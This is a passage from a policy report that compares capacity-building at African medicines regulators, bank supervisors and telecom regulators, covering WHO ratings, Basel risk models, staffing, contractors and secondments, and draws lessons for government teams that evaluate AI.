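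Rwanda moved faster. *The capacity of young national medicine regulatory authorities* found that its regulator had fully implemented 71 per cent of 251 sub-indicators, and the regulator reached level 3 in 2024. WHO benchmarked Uganda's regulator in 2019, and officials were still working through the improvement plan in January 2024, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Strengthening Uganda’s medical products regulatory systems for improved health outcomes*. Uganda was not among the ten in August 2026.

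A team that only evaluates AI models should need less time than a medicines regulator, because it has no supply chain to police. But most of the medicines regulators needed about a decade, even with legal powers, settled methods and steady help from donors.

### Six regulators compared

A 2026 comparison covers the six African regulators that had reached level 3 by June 2024. Five of them filled in a standard questionnaire about their organisation, types of review, timelines, working practices, decisions, and what helped or hindered them. For Egypt, a senior official at the agency collected the answers from its website. Staff of all six agencies are among the authors, so the comparison relies largely on the regulators' own accounts.

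The table converts the target times into months. The 2019 staffing figures for South Africa and Zimbabwe come from Sithole and colleagues.

| Regulator | Staff per million people | Share of funding from government | Wait before assessment starts | Target for the whole approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 30 | not given | not given | 16 months; 8 for biological products |
| Ghana | not given | 22% | 2 to 6 months | 9 months |
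| Nigeria | not given | 22% | about 2 weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| South Africa | 2.9 | 70% | about a year | 17 months for generics, 22 for new drugs |
| Tanzania | 1.76 | 12% | 2 to 8 weeks | 11 months |
| Zimbabwe | 8.8 | none | up to 6 months | 16 months |

More staff per person did not mean faster decisions. Zimbabwe's regulator had five times as many staff per million people as Tanzania's, but in 2023 it took an average of 31 months to approve a generic medicine after a full review, almost twice its target. Tanzania reported an average of 85 days for 359 generics. That figure may understate how long approval takes in Tanzania, since Ngum and colleagues cite a median of 515 days for it to authorise medicines that had gone through the region's joint assessment.

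Population is a poor basis for comparing regulators' staff numbers because a dossier on oxytocin is as long in a country of 2 million people as in one of 60 million. Zanzibar, which has its own regulator, had 88 staff per million people in 2022 and received ten applications. Egypt's agency also manages medicine prices and customs release, which helps explain its size. AI evaluation has similar fixed costs. Testing a model for nurses takes about as many people in Rwanda as in Nigeria, which is one reason small countries find it harder to afford.

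Applications per reviewer are a better measure of workload. In 2022 there were 44 in Rwanda, 36 in Kenya and 19 in Tanzania. Even this measure can't explain Zimbabwe's delays, because its reviewers had only 11 applications each in 2019. Backlogs, the difficulty of the dossiers and slow answers from companies may matter as much.

### How Tanzania came first

The figure of 1.76 staff per million makes Tanzania's success look more surprising than it was. It matches the 103 staff that Sithole and colleagues recorded for 2019, in a population of 58.6 million. But *Strengthening regulation for medical products in Tanzania* (Fimbo, Sillo and colleagues, 2024) reports 250 staff in 2016, and Ngum and colleagues report 336 in 2022, or about five per million. The agency lost responsibility for food and cosmetics in 2019, but it is unlikely to have shrunk by more than half by then and tripled by 2022,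 so the count of 103 probably left some people out.

The number of reviewers is more consistent. Tanzania had 45 in both 2019 and 2022, a large number for the region. Kenya had 28 in 2022 and Mozambique had five in 2019. Tanzania could also call on 36 outside experts in 2019.

Fimbo and colleagues describe how the agency developed. The 2003 law gave the agency's chief executive the power to run it day to day and to spend the fees it collected. Its budget grew from 1.7 billion shillings in 2003/04 to 30 billion in 2015/16, not adjusted for inflation. The team that registers medicines grew from about five people to 15 over roughly the same period, with part-time assessors to help at busy times. Some of them learned by assessing real dossiers at WHO sessions in Copenhagen. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, paid for laboratory equipment and training.

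The authors include staff of the regulator, of WHO and of the Global Fund, all of which have reason to present this as a success. They also studied only Tanzania. Uganda's regulator was also independent of the health ministry, was funded entirely by fees and had 292 staff in 2022, more than six per million people, but it has still not reached level 3. Money and autonomy probably helped Tanzania, but they don't guarantee the rating. Autonomy may not be essential, since Ghana came second with an agency that the 2026 comparison does not class as autonomous.

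A regulator can reach level 3 while short of staff because most of the sub-indicators WHO scores concern laws, procedures, records and plans. The 2026 comparison still judges staffing inadequate at all six agencies. The regulators reported more work than their staff could handle and too little expertise in areas such as biological products. Most African assessors are pharmacists, who can usually judge a copy of an existing drug. Assessing a new drug also requires toxicologists who can interpret animal studies, and Africa probably has few of them. The comparison gives no figure for how many staff would be enough, so its judgment is based mainly on the regulators' own complaints.

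For AI, this suggests hiring people with the specific skills a ministry lacks. A ministry with ten software engineers and no statistician may be less able to evaluate AI than one with three engineers, a statistician and a midwife.

### Who pays, and who leaves

Tanzania's regulator gets about 76 per cent of its $19.1 million budget from fees. Even if all 858 applications in 2022 had been charged the highest rate of $3,500, they would have brought in only $3 million, about a fifth of the fee income. The rest comes from other charges, including licence and inspection fees and a 2 per cent charge on the value of imported medicines.

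An AI evaluation team would find it hard to charge fees as the medicines regulator does. Companies pay the regulator because they cannot sell without its approval, and officials can hold a shipment at the port. An AI developer needs no such approval in most countries, and its model arrives over the internet. A ministry could make a developer pay for testing under a purchase contract, but the developer would probably add the cost to the price. Without licensing powers, the team will depend on the government's budget or on donors. Relying on fees also has a drawback, because it makes a regulator dependent on the companies it judges.

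Regulators also struggle to keep the people they train. *Needs‐driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists* describes a cycle in which agencies hire recent graduates and train them for years, then lose them to private companies just as they become productive. Their regulatory experience makes them valuable to companies, and in many countries agencies can't match private salaries. Agencies fill the gaps with outside evaluators, usually academics, who already have heavy teaching and research loads.

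Regulators that reach level 3 can still struggle to keep staff. Vandy and colleagues list retention as a weakness in both Egypt and Ethiopia. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports high turnover in key leadership roles since 2012. Published accounts seldom seem to quantify staff losses or the gap in pay, so it is hard to say how much raising pay would help.

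AI evaluators may be even harder to keep. A Tanzanian pharmacist who leaves the regulator will often join a company that operates in the country, but a software engineer in Nairobi can work for a company abroad without moving. On a team of four, one resignation could leave a government unable to run a test. Governments can reduce this risk by having at least two people who can do each task and by recording the settings and scoring rules so that a successor can repeat the work.

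### Does a high rating mean safer medicines?

There is little evidence that regulators at higher levels keep out more bad medicines, although good procedures ought to help. Vandy and colleagues describe the risk from substandard and falsified medicines as high at levels 1 and 2, moderate at level 3 and low at level 4. They infer this from what regulators at each level can do, without comparing failure rates.

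Surveys that test medicines show a serious quality problem across Africa. *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. WHO surveys in 2019 and 2020 found quality problems in 190 of the 437 antibiotic and antimalarial samples that had full laboratory tests, though these came from a collection of 1,700 and may not have been typical of it. Neither figure shows whether countries with higher ratings have fewer quality problems.

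Evidence from single countries is mixed. Malawi has not reached level 3, but *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines* found few bad medicines in public and church-run clinics in the country's south, though the problem was worse in private, for-profit outlets. Careful buying by clinics may partly make up for a weak regulator. In Ethiopia, *Lessons from Ethiopian pharmaceutical regulation* described poor-quality products on the market at about the time WHO finished the assessment that led to level 3.

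Tanzania also has gaps in its regulation of medicines despite its rating. *Monitoring, reporting and regulating medicine quality* describes people selling medicines illegally from market stalls, car boots and grocery shops. Fimbo and colleagues write that market surveillance was still not a major focus, although the laboratory was testing more than 2,000 samples a year by 2019/20. Even if assessors review dossiers well, products that never went through the regulator can still harm patients.

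To find out whether the rating predicts safety, researchers would have to buy the same medicines from the same kinds of shop in many countries, test them in one laboratory, and repeat this as regulators' ratings improve. They could not rely on the regulators' own reports, because a better regulator finds more bad medicines and so may look worse.

WHO assesses a regulator's system and its performance separately. A regulator at maturity level 3 or 4 must pass a further performance evaluation before WHO lists it as an authority that others can rely on, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3* explains. WHO has also begun to ask independent experts whether its findings support each rating, and it reassessed South Africa in 2026 before confirming its level 3 rating. The rating is therefore decent evidence that a regulator works in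 an orderly way, but weaker evidence about the medicines on sale.

### What a rating for AI evaluators would measure

A similar rating for AI evaluators could easily reward paperwork. A team might have a published strategy, a testing manual and a seat in the Network, and still miss that a developer had reported only the best of five attempts. The rating would therefore have to include tests of the evaluators themselves.

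Medicines laboratories, including Tanzania's, already take part in proficiency testing, in which organisers send out samples whose contents they know and compare the answers. In an AI version, organisers could give each team a developer's report with planted flaws, such as leaked test questions, an automated judge that nobody had checked in Kiswahili, or results from an older version of the model. The score would be the share of flaws the team found, less a penalty for false alarms. Teams that run tests could also get a small open-weight model with a fault known to the organisers, and two weeks to find it.

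The rating would also need to cover what happened after each evaluation. If a ministry has never delayed, changed or refused a purchase because of an evaluation, either every product was good or the ministry ignored the results. Complaints from clinics and banks could show which harms the evaluators had missed.

WHO rates a medicines regulator at the level of its weakest function. The same rule would suit some AI evaluation work, because a team that tests models well does not protect the public if it cannot get a minister to read the results. But the rule would be unfair to a small state if it covered functions the state had sensibly left to others, such as white-box testing for dangerous capabilities. WHO did not assess Tanzania on the release of vaccine batches, which was outside the scope of its rating. Rwanda could likewise ask to be rated on how well it reads evidence and acts on it,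 without claiming that it can test a frontier model's internals.

Such a rating would go out of date quickly. South Africa's rating lasted four years before WHO confirmed it. In that time, an AI developer may release a dozen models and an evaluation team may lose all its staff. A yearly exercise with new flaws would cost less than going through 268 sub-indicators and would probably reveal more.

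## Technical staff in bank supervision and telecom regulation

Some bank supervisors do work closer to AI evaluation than a medicines assessor's. They judge a complex model that a bank built, runs and can revise, whereas a medicine should stay the same from one batch to the next. The bank knows the model better than the supervisors do, and may save money if they accept it.

### How a supervisor checks a bank's risk model

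A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. The international Basel standards require capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A loan of 100 shillings with a risk weight of 100 per cent needs 8 shillings of capital, while one with a weight of 25 per cent needs only 2. The rules set the weights under the standardised approach, but a bank using the internal ratings-based approach estimates the risk with its own models, if the supervisor approves them.

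For a home loan, the capital needed for each shilling lent is:

*K* = *LGD* × [*N*((*N*⁻¹(*PD*) + √0.15 × *N*⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − *PD*]

*PD* is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and *LGD* is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.15 reflects how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. The bank estimates *PD* and *LGD*, and the rules set the rest.

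Suppose the bank puts *PD* at 1 per cent and *LGD* at 20 per cent. In a one-in-a-thousand bad year, the formula implies that about 11 per cent of borrowers default, which costs the bank 2.2 shillings for every 100 lent. The bank expects to lose 0.2 shillings in an average year and covers that separately, so it needs 2 shillings of capital. If it halves its *PD* estimate to 0.5 per cent, it needs only about 1.25 shillings, a reduction of more than a third.

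A supervisor therefore has to find out whether the estimate is too low. She first checks whether the data include a recession and whether the bank counts a loan as defaulted when it has quietly given the borrower more time. She then compares the model's predictions with what happened.

Comparing a bank's claimed default rate with its actual defaults can miss a large error. A bank with 1,000 home loans and a claimed default rate of 0.5 per cent expects five defaults a year. If the claim is right, ten or more defaults will occur in only about 3 per cent of years, so ten would be good grounds for a challenge. But if the true rate is 1 per cent, double the claim, there will still be fewer than ten defaults in about 46 per cent of years. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even weaker evidence that the claim is right.

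Supervisors can also give several banks the same hypothetical set of loans and compare their estimates. *From Basel I to Basel III* (Ferreira, Jenkinson and Wilson, 2019) reports that such exercises found notable differences between banks. Since the loans were identical, the differences came from the modelling. A government could similarly give several AI developers the same test questions and ask each to predict its model's error rate before the government measures it.

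Checking the models takes people who know statistics, capital rules and how banks manage risk. In their paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ferreira and colleagues write that supervisors may have to authorise and then monitor many models, sometimes hundreds. They warn that this work may divert supervisors' best people from more urgent problems. If each model took one specialist six weeks, 100 models would take about 13 years of one person's work.

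Switzerland, though rich, relied on others for much of this work. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reports that internal models helped the country's two largest banks arrive at risk-weighted assets around 70 per cent below their unweighted assets. External auditors often validated the models. The IMF judged the Swiss supervisor under-resourced in 2014, and in 2019 it urged the country to rely less on auditors because of conflicts of interest. One of the two banks, Credit Suisse, had to merge with the other in 2023, but this is weak evidence against its models because it had strong capital reserves when its customers lost confidence.

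The Basel rules now include two backstops that don't depend on the bank's model. One is a floor based on the standardised approach, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own estimates. The other is a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of their risk. A health ministry could use a similar backstop for AI. If a chatbot can't give a dose without showing the source page in the national guidelines, nurses have some protection even if the ministry's evaluators overrated the model.

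Bank supervisors have two large advantages over AI evaluators. They can usually demand a bank's records and inspect its offices, and they eventually learn from defaults whether the bank's predictions were right. A ministry that uses a chatbot to advise patients may never learn which of them got bad advice unless it deliberately tracks this.

### What the IMF found when it assessed supervisors

The IMF assesses countries against the Basel Core Principles, minimum standards for bank supervision meant for rich and poor countries alike. Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 assessments completed between 2012 and mid-2023. Much of their detail on causes comes from an earlier IMF study, *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), which used software to search the assessors' comments in 47 of those assessments. Twenty-nine of the 47 covered emerging and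 developing economies.

The two studies found these weaknesses:

| Weakness | How common |
|---|---|
| Less independence than the principles require | The vast majority of countries |
| Insufficient or poor-quality data | Nearly two-thirds of assessments |
| Unclear mandate, or an added duty to promote development | About half of countries |
| Serious weaknesses in the rules for corrective action | About a third |
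| Delayed action | A fifth |
| Missing or deficient legal protection for staff | Nearly a fifth |

Lack of independence was the most common institutional weakness, followed by lack of resources, including too few staff, low pay and missing skills. In a summary for the IMF's blog, *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act*, Adrian, Melo and colleagues (2023) write that more than half of jurisdictions lack independent supervisors with a clear mandate, sound internal governance or adequate resources. That figure combines several problems, so it does not mean that more than half are short of staff.

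Political interference took several forms. Some governments could appoint or dismiss supervisors without clear criteria, or filled the governing board with ministers. Others could overturn supervisors' decisions, or controlled their budgets even where banks' fees funded them. Dordevic and colleagues link budget control to staff shortages, because a supervisor that cannot set its own budget struggles to offer competitive pay.

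The ranking probably overstates how often politicians interfere in practice, because assessors also count powers that nobody uses. In Australia, for example, they flagged a minister's right to direct the supervisor on policy, although no minister had ever used it. Assessors' comments also focus on weaknesses, because they are meant to help countries improve.

Dordevic and colleagues then tested whether banks are safer in countries with better-rated supervisors, using data on 8,590 banks in 26 countries. They measured safety with a Z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital. Banks' Z-scores were about twice as high in countries rated one grade higher on the principle covering independence and resources. The link was much weaker for very large banks and for foreign-owned ones, which many poorer countries depend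 on.

We can't tell from this result whether independence or skill matters more, because the same principle covers both, along with resources, accountability and legal protection. A country could get a low grade because a minister dismissed the head of supervision or because it employed only a few inspectors.

Adrian and colleagues give several reasons why supervisors who see a problem fail to act. Supervisors prefer informal warnings, and may keep sending them after a bank has stopped listening. They usually carry the burden of proof, and may fear a lawsuit if the law doesn't protect them. They may also be too close to the banks, or worry that strong action will start a panic. Politicians may accuse them of heavy-handedness, especially while a bank is making healthy profits.

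The American supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had far more resources than most bank supervisors. They had identified several of the bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next. The two sums together were nearly 85 per cent of its deposits.

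Adrian and colleagues recommend "ladders of action", in which a bank that ignores a warning for a set period automatically faces a tougher measure. This reduces how often an official has to find the courage to act.

### Why poorer countries adopted rules written for others

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the standards. Its members come from 28 jurisdictions, including only two of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, India and Indonesia (Jones, *The Puzzle*, 2020). The first standard, Basel I (1988), is fairly simple. Basel II (2004) let banks use internal models. Basel III, written after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, raised capital requirements and added rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice.

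The Basel Committee wrote its standards with large international banks in mind, and countries outside it have no duty to adopt them. Yet *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) reports a 2015 survey in which 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions were implementing or preparing to implement parts of Basel II, and 81 were doing so for Basel III. Jones calls this a puzzle because many of these countries have small banks that operate only domestically.

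She attributes this to reputation and competition as well as safety, and gives the example of Iran. Three days after other countries lifted sanctions in January 2016, Iran's central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards. Foreign companies wanted to invest but saw the country's banks as a critical weakness.

Jones and other researchers studied ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a bank regulator. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) sorts these eleven cases into four groups. The table adds reasons drawn mainly from *Basel standards and developing countries* (VoxEU, 2018), a summary by three of the researchers.

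| Case | Adoption of Basel II and III | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | None | Isolated banks; a government that wanted to direct credit |
| Angola | Mock | Political insiders who benefited from weak supervision |
| Nigeria | Mock | Large banks that wanted to expand abroad; weaker ones that might not cope |
| Vietnam | Mock | A wish for a "common language" with foreign banks' home supervisors |
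| Bolivia | Selective | Regulators who admired Basel III; a ministry that preferred lending targets |
| Kenya | Selective | A regulator that chose the simpler parts |
| Tanzania | Selective | Led by the regulator |
| Ghana | Ambitious | Politicians who wanted a financial hub |
| Rwanda | Ambitious | Politicians who wanted a financial hub |
| Pakistan | Ambitious | Politicians, regulators and banks that all looked abroad |
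| West African union | Ambitious | Shared regulators, encouraged by peers and the IMF |

Mock adoption means that a country has rules on paper but does not follow them. Basel II took effect in Nigeria in 2014. GEG's *Nigeria*, a summary from Oxford University's Global Economic Governance Programme, says that mock compliance is evident in the process there and that banks vary widely in capacity. In Angola, banks lent to political insiders, often without collateral, which helped the regime keep its supporters. According to Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen's *Angola*, opposition to tougher supervision was strong until an economic crisis in 2009 and a later fall in oil prices weakened it.

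Ambitious adoption of the Basel standards doesn't necessarily mean better supervision either. According to the programme's GEG project page, there is surprisingly little evidence that complying with them makes banks in developing countries more stable. The eleven cases explain why governments chose their rules, but were not designed to measure whether the rules prevented bank failures.

Governments face the same temptation with AI. A country can join an international declaration or announce a testing institute to impress investors and developers, then leave the institute without staff. Outsiders could easily mistake this for the capacity to evaluate AI, since they rarely see whether anyone runs the tests or reads the results.

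### The strain on supervisors, and the case for simpler rules

Few poorer countries adopted the hardest standards, which rely on banks' internal models. According to te Velde, less than 20 per cent of non-members did so. African regulators were more optimistic at first, but Gottschalk (2014), in *Institutional Challenges for Effective Banking Regulation and Supervision in Sub-Saharan Africa*, shows that interest in the most advanced models faded between surveys in 2008 and 2012. He thinks regulators came to see that the rules did not suit them. They had little capacity to check complex models, and their countries lacked the large, reliable databases needed to run them.

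His figures, from a World Bank survey in 2011, show how few people were available:

| Country | Bank supervisors | With over 10 years' experience | With a postgraduate degree | Inspections per bank in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 79 | 29 | 38% | 5 |
| Kenya | 60 | 30 | 80% | not given |
| Tanzania | 52 | 19 | 90% | 5 |
| Zimbabwe | 45 | 8 | 50% | 2 |
| Ethiopia | 27 | 4 | 4% | 3 |
| Burundi | 26 | 4 | 8% | 2 |
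| Malawi | 25 | 11 | 50% | 5 |

The numbers are old, but they show that headcount is a poor guide to what a supervisory agency can do. Malawi had about as many supervisors as Burundi but inspected each bank more than twice as often. Across all the African countries in the survey, the correlation between the number of supervisors and the number of inspections was only 0.17, perhaps partly because some countries have more banks to inspect.

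Like medicines regulators, bank supervisors lose trained staff to private employers, as Gottschalk reports of Uganda. He also found that governments described their skills differently to different audiences. IMF and World Bank assessors found shortages of trained staff in many African countries, but few countries reported a shortage in a 2012 survey for investors by the accounting firm KPMG. A government that wants to know whether it can evaluate AI should therefore be wary of what it tells investors about its skills.

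Beck and colleagues argue that the strain comes from Basel III's complexity rather than its capital requirements, since most low- and lower-middle-income countries already require more capital than it does. Complex rules take staff from other work and give banks more room to exploit what supervisors don't know. They may also miss the main local risks. In a country that depends on copper or coffee, a fall in the price threatens banks more than the complex derivatives that worried the Basel Committee.

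Ferreira and colleagues set out how to make the rules simpler without making them weaker:

- Use the standardised approach. No country has to allow internal models.
- Where the rules allow complicated exceptions, drop them. For example, a regulator can deduct certain doubtful assets from capital in full.
- Where trading risks are small and similar across banks, charge every bank a flat amount of extra capital.
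- Change thresholds that don't fit. Basel treats a firm with sales below €50 million as small or medium-sized, which would cover too many companies in a poor country.
- Spend the time saved on risks that matter locally, such as loans in dollars to people who earn in local currency.

Simplifying a standard also takes skill, because somebody has to read all of it, decide which parts matter and defend the result to a minister who wants "global best practice". Beck and colleagues think the Committee should do more of this work itself by designing standards that poorer countries can easily adapt. They also point out that a regulator told to go slowly lacks a credible way to show foreign investors that its banks are sound.

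Ferreira and colleagues are more cautious about departing from the standards and would do so only for clear reasons. Common rules make banks easier to compare and discourage countries from weakening regulation to attract business. Both papers favor simpler rules that are just as strict, so they disagree less than they appear to.

Gottschalk goes further and says that assessors hold African supervisors to too high a standard. He notes that African banks came through the 2007–2009 crisis almost unharmed, which suggests that their supervision worked reasonably well. But he also describes African financial systems as the least integrated with the rest of the world, so isolation may have protected the banks more than supervision did.

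The argument for simplicity applies well to AI. A small ministry could require every chatbot that advises patients to pass the same 300-question test, keep a record of its answers and refer difficult cases to a person. Officials could enforce those rules without understanding how the models work internally. They would still need specialists for dangers the test can't reveal, such as hidden backdoors.

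### What telecom regulators need to know

Telecom regulators also depend on figures from the companies they oversee, and three of their tasks need specialists.

Spectrum engineers decide who may transmit on which radio frequencies, from where and at what power. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, but hills and buildings complicate this, so engineers have to model the terrain and then measure the signals on the ground. They have less work to do on phones themselves, because many regulators accept test results from foreign laboratories.

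Economists and accountants work out what a network costs to run. When a customer of one company calls a customer of another, the first company pays the second a termination charge. If the relevant part of a network costs 10 billion shillings a year to run and carries 20 billion minutes of calls, the cost is 0.5 shillings a minute. A dominant company gains from a higher cost figure, because smaller rivals then pay more to reach its customers. It also holds most of the data, so the regulator needs someone who can tell whether the accounts include costs unrelated to calls.

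Kenya's regulator decided to cut this charge from 0.99 to 0.12 shillings a minute from January 2022. Safaricom, the largest operator, challenged the decision before a tribunal, and the two sides settled on an interim 0.58 shillings while the regulator prepared a new cost study. The regulator was willing to confront a powerful company, but it probably lacked a study it was confident it could defend.

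Other engineers measure service quality, often by driving around with test phones that make calls automatically. If 20 of 1,000 calls drop, the measured rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. A regulator that wants to fine a company for exceeding a limit of 2 per cent needs many more calls, and staff who can calculate how many.

Jon Stern, an economist who studies utility regulation, argued in 2000 that small and poor countries may have too few specialists to copy the regulators of rich ones. With Preetum Domah and Michael Pollitt, he later examined staff numbers at electricity regulators in richer and poorer countries. They found evidence that a regulator needs a minimum number of staff, however few customers it serves.

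Fixed staffing needs are a heavier burden for small states. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator needs 30 people plus one for every 200,000 customers. A country with 1 million customers would need 35 people, or 35 per million customers, while one with 20 million would need 130, or 6.5 per million. The research on electricity applies to telecom only by analogy, but spectrum plans and cost models probably have similar fixed costs.

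Few studies seem to test whether telecom regulators with more specialists get better results in poor states, but there is more evidence on regulators' independence. The economist Scott Wallsten compared 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997. He found that privatising the state telephone company did little for service by itself, but was associated with better results where countries also had a separate regulator. These regulators may still have had unskilled staff or faced interference from ministers.

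### Buying the skill from a monitoring firm

Some African governments taxed international calls or set a minimum price for them but had to rely on the operators' own counts, so they hired private firms to measure telephone traffic. A monitoring firm collects data on each call, such as its route and length, and compares the total with what the operators declared. It also looks for SIM boxes, which disguise foreign calls as cheap local ones, by placing calls from abroad and checking whether they arrive showing a local number.

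Tanzania's telecom regulator signed a contract in 2013 with SGS, a Swiss inspection company, and Global Voice Group (GVG), a monitoring firm. The companies built and ran a system that monitored international traffic, fraud, service quality and mobile-money transactions, and handed it over in early 2019. For about five years, the contractors had much of the practical skill. After the handover, the regulator had the equipment, but it would also need staff who could notice when a change in an operator's network made the system miscount.

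Ghana's contracts caused more conflict. In 2013, journalists reported that the revenue authority had paid about 74 million cedis for traffic monitoring to a contractor that had no equipment connected to the operators' networks. The contractor insisted that it had done the work. IMANI, a think tank in Accra, criticized a later five-year contract with Kelni GVG, worth about $89 million, arguing that the state was paying too much for work it could already do. Two citizens went to court over the privacy of their call data. The government replied that the system would protect tax revenue and could not listen to calls.

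These disputes were mostly about price, procurement and privacy. But a government without its own engineers also struggles to tell whether a contractor has done the job. One cheap check is to place 1,000 calls of known length and see how many the contractor's system records. A ministry that hires a firm to test an AI model could likewise slip in some answers that its own clinicians have already marked, and compare the marks. The ministry should also avoid tying the firm's pay to its findings, because the firm would then gain from finding more.

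A regulator can have the equipment and still lack a secure legal basis for using it. Kenya's telecom regulator tried to install a system for detecting counterfeit phones, but critics said it could expose people's call records. The High Court blocked the system in 2018, and the regulator did not win in the Supreme Court until 2023.

### Lack of skill or lack of political backing?

Records written before a failure help to tell the two apart. If officials described the problem and nobody acted, more training would probably not have prevented it. If they had the information but missed the problem, they needed more skill or time. They may also never have had the information, a serious possibility given that nearly two-thirds of the IMF's assessments found insufficient or poor-quality data.

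By this test, Silicon Valley Bank was mainly a failure to act, although American reviews partly blamed a shortage of examiners for at least one of that year's bank failures. Angola more clearly lacked political support, because the people whose backing was needed for tougher supervision were benefiting from its absence. In the case of Kenya's termination charge, by contrast, the regulator seems to have been willing to act but to have had too little technical evidence.

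The evidence from banking points to weak political backing more often than to lack of skill. The IMF's assessors found insufficient independence more often than insufficient resources. Part of the skill shortage also had a political cause, since governments that control a supervisor's budget can keep its pay too low to attract specialists. The evidence is weaker for telecom, where the best-known disputes involve both problems.

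Skill matters more as the task becomes more technical. Without a statistician, even a fully independent supervisor has to accept a bank's default rates without being able to check them, and would do better to refuse internal models altogether. Most poorer countries refused them, and this may be the most useful precedent for a ministry that can't yet judge an AI developer's evidence.

A government can settle part of the political question before it hires anyone by adapting the IMF's ladder of action for its AI purchase contract. If evaluators find a dangerous fault in the childbirth chatbot, the developer might have 14 days to respond and 30 days to fix it. If the fault remained, the service would stop in the affected clinics unless the minister overruled the evaluators and published written reasons for keeping it.

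## Secondment

A ministry that can't hire a statistician may be able to borrow one. Secondment means placing an expert from one organisation in another for a fixed period, and the expert can go in either direction. A British evaluator might spend a year in Kigali, or a Rwandan one might spend it in London. The usual arrangements are as follows:

| Form | Who usually pays | Who directs the work | What can remain afterwards |
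|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign expert fills a post | A donor, sometimes with a share from the host | The host ministry | The finished work, but little skill unless the expert also teaches |
| A foreign adviser works beside local staff | A donor or the adviser's organisation | The host and the sender, under an agreed plan | Local colleagues' skills and better procedures |
| Local staff go to a stronger body | The home government pays salaries; a donor often pays for travel | The stronger body | The skills of those who come back and stay |
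| A company or university lends staff | The lender, unless the government refunds the salary | The government, in principle | Software and documents, since the person usually goes back |

People easily confuse filling a post with advising, because the same person can do both. In the childbirth evaluation, a borrowed statistician could work out the sample size and analyse the results herself within weeks. Teaching two officials to do this work would take longer, but they could then repeat the evaluation when the developer changed the model.

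### Economists on two-year postings

The ODI Fellowship Scheme, run by a London research organisation now called ODI Global, has sent more than 1,000 junior economists and statisticians to governments in over 40 countries since 1963. The consultancy Ecorys (2021) evaluated it for its largest funder, the British foreign ministry. Between 2015 and 2020 the scheme posted 266 fellows to 37 countries on a budget of £23 million, or about £86,000 per fellow. That is £43,000 a year if each stayed for two years. The fellows are cheap partly because they are early in their careers. ODI Global's *ODI Fellowship Scheme 2026* puts current first-year pay at about £32,600 after tax.

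Ecorys found strong evidence that fellows improved the skills of the people they worked with, but "only modest evidence" that their contributions could last. Many host ministries had high staff turnover, so the people the fellows had trained moved on. Contributions lasted longer when fellows had improved an existing system, given formal courses or left training materials behind.

Ecorys' *Evaluation of the ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021) gives the best example of lasting skill, from Uganda. A fellow joined the finance ministry's new debt department in 2015, when it had few processes or trained staff. She spent the first year building a database and reforming how the government dealt with the banks that buy its debt. In the second year, she taught her colleagues to use the new systems, with formal training every week. When she left, the department had a working domestic debt team and no longer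 needed a fellow.

A fellow can also be worth the money even if local staff gain no lasting skills. In Rwanda, a fellow and colleagues showed that the country had overestimated how much electricity it would need, and the government halved its target for investment in power stations. An AI evaluator who stopped a single bad purchase might save enough money to cover the cost of the posting.

Many postings went less well. Fellows and hosts were often unsure whether the fellow's job was to do the work or to teach it, and some fellows had too little to do when they arrived. In 12 countries, at least half of the fellows surveyed called poor line management a significant constraint. A ministry that has never evaluated a model is likely to have the same problems, since nobody there knows what to ask an evaluator to do. It could start by writing down one decision it needs to make and the deadline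 for making it.

The evidence comes mostly from people who took part. Ecorys surveyed 281 fellows and 142 supervisors and held 120 interviews, but 45 per cent of supervisors did not answer the survey, and ODI had made little effort to find out what happened after fellows left. The evidence of lasting skill may therefore be modest partly because of a lack of measurement.

Hosts also depend on a foreign budget. Britain supplied 86 per cent of the money from 2015 to 2020, and ODI Global's *FCDO support to Fellowship Scheme 2022 to 2025* lists the current British grant as ending in December 2026.

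### IMF advisers, resident and regional

The IMF sends more senior people, who cost much more. *The IMF and Capacity Development* (Jensen and Kell, 2022) puts the standard cost of a long-term expert at $314,990 a year, so a resident adviser costs about $1 million over three years in a ministry. Salary accounts for $173,070 of the yearly cost. The rest covers benefits, which can include housing, home leave and schooling for the expert's children.

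Other long-term experts work from regional centres and visit several countries. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020* found that this saved money and eased the worry that resident advisers do the work instead of building local capacity. IMF staff were also concerned that a full-time expert could weaken a government's incentive to develop its own people. Some governments and donors still prefer a resident adviser, particularly in fragile states, where close and continuous contact matters more. The IMF expected to raise the number of long-term experts and resident advisers serving those states from 42 to 72.

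More advice doesn't necessarily help. In Liberia, pressure to deliver on a dedicated fund appears to have led IMF staff to increase their support well beyond what the government could absorb.

Nobody seems to know how much skill IMF advisers pass on. The evaluation office found that the IMF had not systematically compared the cost-effectiveness of the different ways it gives help. Jensen and Kell matched costs with outcomes for about 160 projects but could not draw firm conclusions from the data. Recipients rate the IMF's help very highly, though they almost always get it free.

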